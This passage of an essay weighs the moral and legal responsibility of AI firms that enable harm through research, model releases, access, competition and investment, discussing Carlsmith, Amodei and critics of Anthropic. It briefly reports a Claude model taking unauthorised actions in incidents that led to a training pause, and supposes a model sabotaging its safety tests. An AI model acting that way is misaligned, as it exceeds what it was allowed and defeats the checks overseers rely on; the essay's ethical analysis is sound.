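- A company whose operations, products or services are directly linked to harm through a business relationship, without having contributed to it, should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm. It doesn't have to provide a remedy itself.

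John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, explained in 2017 that contribution and direct linkage lie on a continuum. Where a company falls depends on how much it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how well it tried to reduce the danger.

If Firm B had tested its model and checked its customers, it might have been only directly linked to the attack on the hospitals. Because it did little of either, it contributed. Firm A is harder to classify because it has no business relationship with the people who read its paper. It either contributed to the harm or falls outside the principles. UN officials have confirmed that even a minority shareholding can count as a business relationship, so a fund that owns part of Firm B should press it to test its models. A court would still be very unlikely to make the fund pay the hospitals.

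### Where the law hardly reaches

Courts can deal with companies that supply a model much more easily than with companies that spread ideas, ambition or money:

| Route | How the law can reach the enabler | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Negligence, product liability, or aiding and abetting if the company favours a customer it knows to be dangerous | Proving that the company was careless and that the attacker needed its model |
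| Releasing weights | Negligence or product liability | The developer knows nothing about particular users, and some open-source software is exempt |
| Publishing a technique | Aiding and abetting, if the authors meant to help with a crime | Free speech |
| Inspiring rivals | Negligence, if the company set up a dangerous race | Rivals make their own decisions, and the law encourages competition |
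| Providing or attracting capital | Very little, unless the investor took part in the wrong | Shareholders aren't normally liable for what a company does |

To test whether morality explains these gaps, suppose the practical obstacles disappeared and a hospital had emails proving that Firm B would never have built its model without Firm A's paper. A suit over the paper would still run into the US Constitution's protection of speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. Few AI researchers intend to help anyone do harm. Yet researchers could deserve serious blame if they published a method without good reason, knowing that a reckless company was waiting for it. Courts leave them alone mainly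 because judges who could punish careless publication could also suppress much valuable research.

Perfect evidence would make less difference to the liability of a company that inspired its rivals. Suppose the emails showed that Firm B hurried only because Firm A's product was popular. Most people still wouldn't want Firm A to compensate the hospital, because customers benefit when companies make better products, and Firm B could have competed carefully. Here the law seems to match morality fairly closely.

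The law can also recognise exceptions. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing each other to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its free speech defence. The judges distinguished the contest from ordinary business attractions because the station had created a race on public roads and kept urging listeners on. Launching a good chatbot is much more like an ordinary attraction. A company that publicly tries to make a careless rival hurry is a little closer to the radio station, but the rival has less excuse than the teenagers did because it has lawyers and a board.

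The gap in liability for investors is mostly deliberate. Governments limit shareholders' losses to what they invested because few people would buy shares if they could lose their homes over one accident. That is a good reason to protect someone with a pension, but it has little bearing on the moral responsibility of a fund that knew Firm B was reckless and gave it the money to build its model. When a company merely makes investors enthusiastic about AI, the larger obstacle to liability is proof, because nobody can show which of the company's successes persuaded which investor.

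The law also works badly when harm is spread across many people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because harms to society fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. They studied disclosure, not court cases, and didn't look at companies that enable their rivals. But a faster and more careless AI race would also endanger almost everyone a little, and there might be no one well placed to sue until after a disaster.

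## When is enabling justified, and what does the enabler then owe?

Because courts reach so few enablers, a company like Firm A mostly has to judge for itself whether its contribution is justified. Carlsmith published a careful defence of taking part when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that.

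### The case for taking part

Carlsmith thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic. He weighs what the company adds to racing, acceleration and risky deployment against the things a leading company can do unusually well, such as demonstrating dangerous behaviour in its own models, publishing alignment research, setting an example of good testing and supporting regulation. He is wary of relying on the company to do any of these things when doing so would badly damage its business.

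He also warns that the comparison can mislead, because without Anthropic its safety researchers would be working somewhere else. If they would have done 70% as much good at universities, in government or at other companies, Anthropic deserves credit for only the remaining 30%.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it anyway. He thinks benefits such as medical cures and economic growth don't currently justify anyone in building it, because we could have them at less risk by waiting until we understand it better. He adds that people can misuse the argument that others will build it, for example by saying so and adding that they want to be part of the action. Like Glover's scientist, a company that argues someone else would take its place has to show that it will do the job better.

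Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons not to pause include AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He also thinks it is possible to build AI safely.

Carlsmith thinks some safety advocates have been too fastidious about safety research that might speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides and doesn't pursue them. The history of human feedback and induction heads gives his view some support. A researcher who published nothing that could help anyone build a better model would have to withhold most work on how models work, including research that rivals need to make their own models safer. But a researcher who accepts some acceleration still has to take it into account. Carlsmith says Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up the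 field, and mentions Amodei's work on early GPT models.

### If every company made the same argument

Suppose two firms each build superintelligence because the other will. If each would stop provided the other did, they could remove both justifications by agreeing to stop. Some people conclude that a company should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, which would presumably be not to race. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend a similar approach to publication.

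Carlsmith replies that some companies, and some that might enter the race, seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. Following a shared policy makes sense among people who reason alike, because each can expect the others to reach the same decision, but it doesn't influence a rival who isn't reasoning that way. He accepts that some decision theories might imply that a company should follow the policy these rivals would adopt if they had better values, but he finds this less natural.

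This is a good reply to someone who wants Anthropic to shut down alone, but it doesn't justify going at full speed. Suppose three companies would slow down together, while a fourth never would and is nine months behind. The three could spend up to nine extra months on safety before the fourth caught up. The fourth company's refusal limits how long the others can wait, but doesn't excuse them for racing one another.

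Rivals can also change their minds. The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026. Such responses are easy to give, but a company whose defence depends on its rivals refusing to slow down has to keep checking whether they still refuse.

Anthropic has made a similar argument about acting alone. In June 2026 it said that a pause by one laboratory would change who led the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it, and said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics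 aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Some critics think it is wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent, even if doing so lowers the total risk. Coxon, for example, complained that the companies were "gambling with our lives." Carlsmith partly agrees, since he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

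A defender could answer with invented figures. Without Firm A, its rivals would create a 12% chance of catastrophe. With Firm A, the rivals copy some of its precautions and create only an 8% chance, but Firm A's own models add 3 percentage points, for a total of 11%. Firm A imposes a 3% risk on everybody and still leaves everybody slightly safer. The people it endangers are the same people it protects, which makes this different from sacrificing one person to save two.

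The answer would be convincing if everyone could see the figures and agree to them, but the figures are Firm A's own estimates, and it hasn't asked anyone else to accept the risk. A surgeon also imposes a risk to reduce a larger one, but only after asking the patient. If Firm A's models really added 5%, the total would be 13%, and the company would have made everyone less safe while believing it had made them safer.

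Ignorance does little to excuse a developer that gets the figures wrong. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) cites Amodei's acknowledgement that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. A developer that knows how little it understands can foresee that its model may behave unexpectedly, so it has a reason to test more and move more slowly.

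Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment turns out to be very hard, a careful company could do everything it planned and still fail.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it read like a full justification for not taking the job, and suggested that he work towards an international treaty instead. Carlsmith supports global restraint but doesn't want to rely on it alone, and he thinks people inside companies can promote it too. Another reader thought Carlsmith and the first reader simply disagreed about how strong the objections were, which seems fairer than accusing Carlsmith of rationalising.

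### Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes his description of Anthropic's reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The reasoning Coxon describes is close to Carlsmith's defence, and he left because of it.

Even so, both men may have made the right decision. Carlsmith thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm, although staff normally strengthen whatever the company is already doing. He joined to work on Claude's character. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he had less good to weigh against his contribution to the race.

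Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later, and thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He had been there for only four months, so his account is weak evidence about past misconduct, but he had no Anthropic shares to protect because he left two months before his would have vested.

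Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the safety researcher Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate", and that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Lichtenberg also points out that the enormous audience for Coxon's posts doesn't make them more credible, since people often repeat a claim mainly because others do.

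Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but said this didn't mean halting training. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, and he objected to private companies making such decisions. He and Amodei therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about the danger.

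### Trusting the company

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that the September plan relies on the industry to regulate itself, in ways that suit Anthropic. Amodei invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company, because they would earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earn.

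Amodei has a partial answer, since he also asked governments to require rivals to accept evaluators. In November he outlined legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. But until such a law passes, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given.

Critics have also accused Anthropic of going back on its commitments. Carlsmith discusses several of these complaints:

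- Some early investors seem to have believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Carlsmith thinks that breaking such a promise would count against the company. But he also thinks it was genuinely reluctant, because it had taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier.
- Anthropic narrowed its safety policy so that some protections against the theft of model weights no longer covered employees with access to them. Carlsmith hadn't examined this closely and thought the change might be reasonable, but he said it showed the limits of voluntary policies.
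- The company used to have secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. It has since ended the practice and no longer enforces the old agreements.

Anthropic later overhauled its safety policy again. Fortune (2026) reported that the new version constrained the company much less, while Anthropic called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions.

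Anthropic's ownership structure offers limited reassurance. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic described a trust that elects most of the board, and a company of the seven founders that holds just over half the votes on almost everything else. This helps the founders resist investors who want faster profits, but it doesn't protect the public if the founders make mistakes.

None of this shows that Anthropic does more harm than good. But Carlsmith's defence relies on a prediction about how the company will behave, and its critics have given reasons to be less confident in that prediction when caution would be expensive. Anthropic's record also includes costly restraint, such as holding back the first version of Claude, so it doesn't justify assuming the worst.

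### Credit and blame for being copied

Amodei says Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by starting a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them.

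If Anthropic takes credit when rivals copy its safety practices, it seems it should also accept responsibility when they copy its capabilities. Rivals choose freely in both cases, so a company that claims part of the credit for a rival's decision to test more carefully can't deny all responsibility for a rival's decision to hurry.

The company could say that it wanted rivals to copy its safety practices, not its capabilities. That intention affects how much praise or blame it deserves, but an enabler can be responsible for a harm it foresaw but didn't want, like the father who handed over the car keys. The company could also argue that rivals would have become more capable without it but wouldn't have adopted its precautions. This is a better argument, because the company can then deserve more credit for the precautions than blame for the capabilities. But it has to consider what would have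 happened anyway to both, since new laws or a frightening accident might have made rivals adopt the same precautions.

Suppose four rivals of Firm A each have a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident, so together they would cause an average of four per century. They copy a safety test from Firm A that cuts this risk by a quarter, but they also rush to match Firm A's products. If rushing raises the risk by half, each rival's annual risk becomes 1% × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125%, and together they would cause 4.5 accidents per century. If rushing raises the risk by only a fifth, they would cause 3.6. But if Firm A itself has a 0.5% chance per year of causing an accident, the total in this second case is 4.1, slightly more than if Firm A had never existed, even though every rival has become safer.

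Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy despite its mistakes. An assessment of that record can support the strategy only if it counts the acceleration as well as the precautions that rivals copied.

Even a good overall record wouldn't cancel what the company owed to particular people. A doctor who has saved ten patients still has to compensate the one she carelessly injured.

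### How much a responsibility asks of people

Barry and Øverland measure the strength of a responsibility in two ways. A responsibility is constraining if people can't justify violating it by pointing to what they would lose by complying or the good they would do by violating it. It is demanding if people who have violated it must accept large losses to put things right.

*Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* applies this to Susan, one of the people whose waste killed Sally. Suppose Susan knows that other people's waste will kill Sally whether or not Susan adds her own, and that adding it will save two other people. Barry thinks she may add it. But if Sally would survive without Susan's waste, he thinks Susan may not add it, even to save the two. So the responsibility constrains Susan less when she makes no difference to whether Sally dies. It still constrains her a good deal, because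 she can't justify polluting the river just to avoid a trip to the dump.

Suppose instead that Susan will lose her job unless she pollutes the river. Barry isn't sure this would justify polluting it, but he thinks she would owe Sally compensation even if it did. If nobody could make the other polluters pay, she might owe much more than a tiny fraction of the total. So someone with a good reason for contributing to a harm can act permissibly and still owe the victim compensation.

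Firm A's position is easier to justify than Susan's in one respect, because Susan knows that Sally will die, while Firm A only creates a risk. Ordinary life would be impossible if nobody could impose a small risk for a good reason. This helps justify publishing a useful method that might contribute to an attack, but it helps much less if Firm A thinks it is risking everyone's life.

Barry also discusses what people should do if they won't do what they ought to. An army that fights an unjust war should still avoid killing civilians, although sparing them doesn't make the war just. Similarly, someone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't build frontier models at all can still want it to build them carefully. The company can't cite that care as proof that it was right to build them.

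### Duties for each route

An enabler's duties depend on what it supplied and what it can still control:

| Route | Before acting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a technique | Leave out details that mainly help careless or hostile readers, and warn likely victims first | Fund defences, and compensate victims whose losses can be traced to the paper |
| Releasing weights | Test what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and sell limited access first | Warn people quickly about new dangers and fund defences, since recall is impossible |
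| Selling access | Check customers who want the riskiest abilities, and watch for copying | Cut off dangerous users, tell their targets, and compensate victims of careless sales |
| Inspiring rivals | Avoid exaggerating results or goading careless companies | Share safety methods and support common limits |
| Attracting capital | Describe the risks honestly, and choose investors who will accept delays | Spend part of the gains on defences |

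Restraint matters most when the enabler will lose control of what it shares, as it does when it releases a model's weights. A company that sells access can start with a few trusted customers and expand access as it learns. Its precautions should include defences against distillation.

Warning those at risk is usually the easiest duty to fulfill, so a company needs a very good reason to neglect it. Firm A knows what its method can do and roughly when Firm B could use it, while the hospitals may know neither. Firm A can warn them privately to avoid alerting attackers.

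The earlier example of the 120 hospitals, which were installing protection at 5 a month, shows how much funding defences could help. Publishing raised the expected number of attacks from 0.9 to 3.6. If Firm A publishes but pays for enough extra engineers to raise the rate to 7 a month from the start, only 36 hospitals are unprotected when Firm B's model goes on sale in month 12, and the last of them is protected about five months later. The expected number of attacks then falls to about 0.9, the same as with secrecy. If Firm A waits six months before it starts paying, it needs to raise the rate to about 8.5 a month to get the same result.

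Paying for defences can justify publishing without removing the duty to compensate. Firm A would still owe the victims compensation, even though the total number of attacks is the same and it could say that it had done no harm overall. All of the attacks would now happen before month 18, and Firm B's model wouldn't have been on sale then without Firm A's paper. The victims are therefore hospitals that would have escaped at that time, and each of them can complain that it was attacked because of the paper.

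Companies that inspire rivals or attract investors owe less to particular victims, but there are still easy things they can do. Firm A can launch a good product without claiming that whoever comes second will fail, and it can give Firm B its safety tests for free. Sharing tests helps most if Firm B is hurrying because of Firm A, since Firm B is then tempted to cut spending on testing.

### What remains when the enabling was justified

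If Firm A was right to publish, it doesn't deserve punishment and needn't promise never to do it again. It should still have chosen the least dangerous way of achieving its purpose, so the duties to limit access, warn people and fund defences remain. If publishing the full code brought no extra benefit, a good reason for publishing the idea wouldn't justify releasing the code.

On Barry's account, Firm A also still has a duty to compensate, but it isn't obvious that it should pay the whole amount. Firm B and the attacker should pay first, because they acted wrongly. If millions of people benefited from the method, they could share the cost through a public fund, just as taxpayers compensate people whose land the government takes for a road. Firm A should pay more if it made large profits from the method.

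No developer could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed them. So a developer that fears one has to meet its responsibility in advance, by spending more on prevention and accepting more delay than it would for a harm it could put right later. Barry thinks it is permissible to impose heavier burdens on people who contribute to a harm than on bystanders. On that view, a government wouldn't wrong the developer by forcing it to spend the money.

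If a company builds dangerous AI only because others will, its justification ends when the others are willing to stop, so it should be ready to stop too. Carlsmith therefore thinks Anthropic should be ready to support an effective agreement. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out alone, and either campaign for restraint or publish alignment research for everyone to use. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

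Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. That condition is hard to meet, because a company could doubt its own methods for years without believing that no method would ever work. A more useful promise would name a result that triggers a pause, such as a model sabotaging its safety tests, and let outsiders check whether it had happened.

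Anthropic has shown that it can pause training for a while, although its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said when it loosened its safety policy that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei revealed a training delay in November. These decisions count in the company's favour, but a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race.

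Whether a company can afford to stop depends on commitments it makes long before it needs to. Suppose Firm A has £10 billion in cash and would lose £1 billion a month if it stopped training and selling new models. It could wait ten months for its rivals to join it, or for its researchers to solve a problem. If it then signs contracts for chips and data centres that raise the loss to £5 billion a month, it could wait only two months. Its managers may still intend to keep their promise to stop, but they will have made it much harder to do so.
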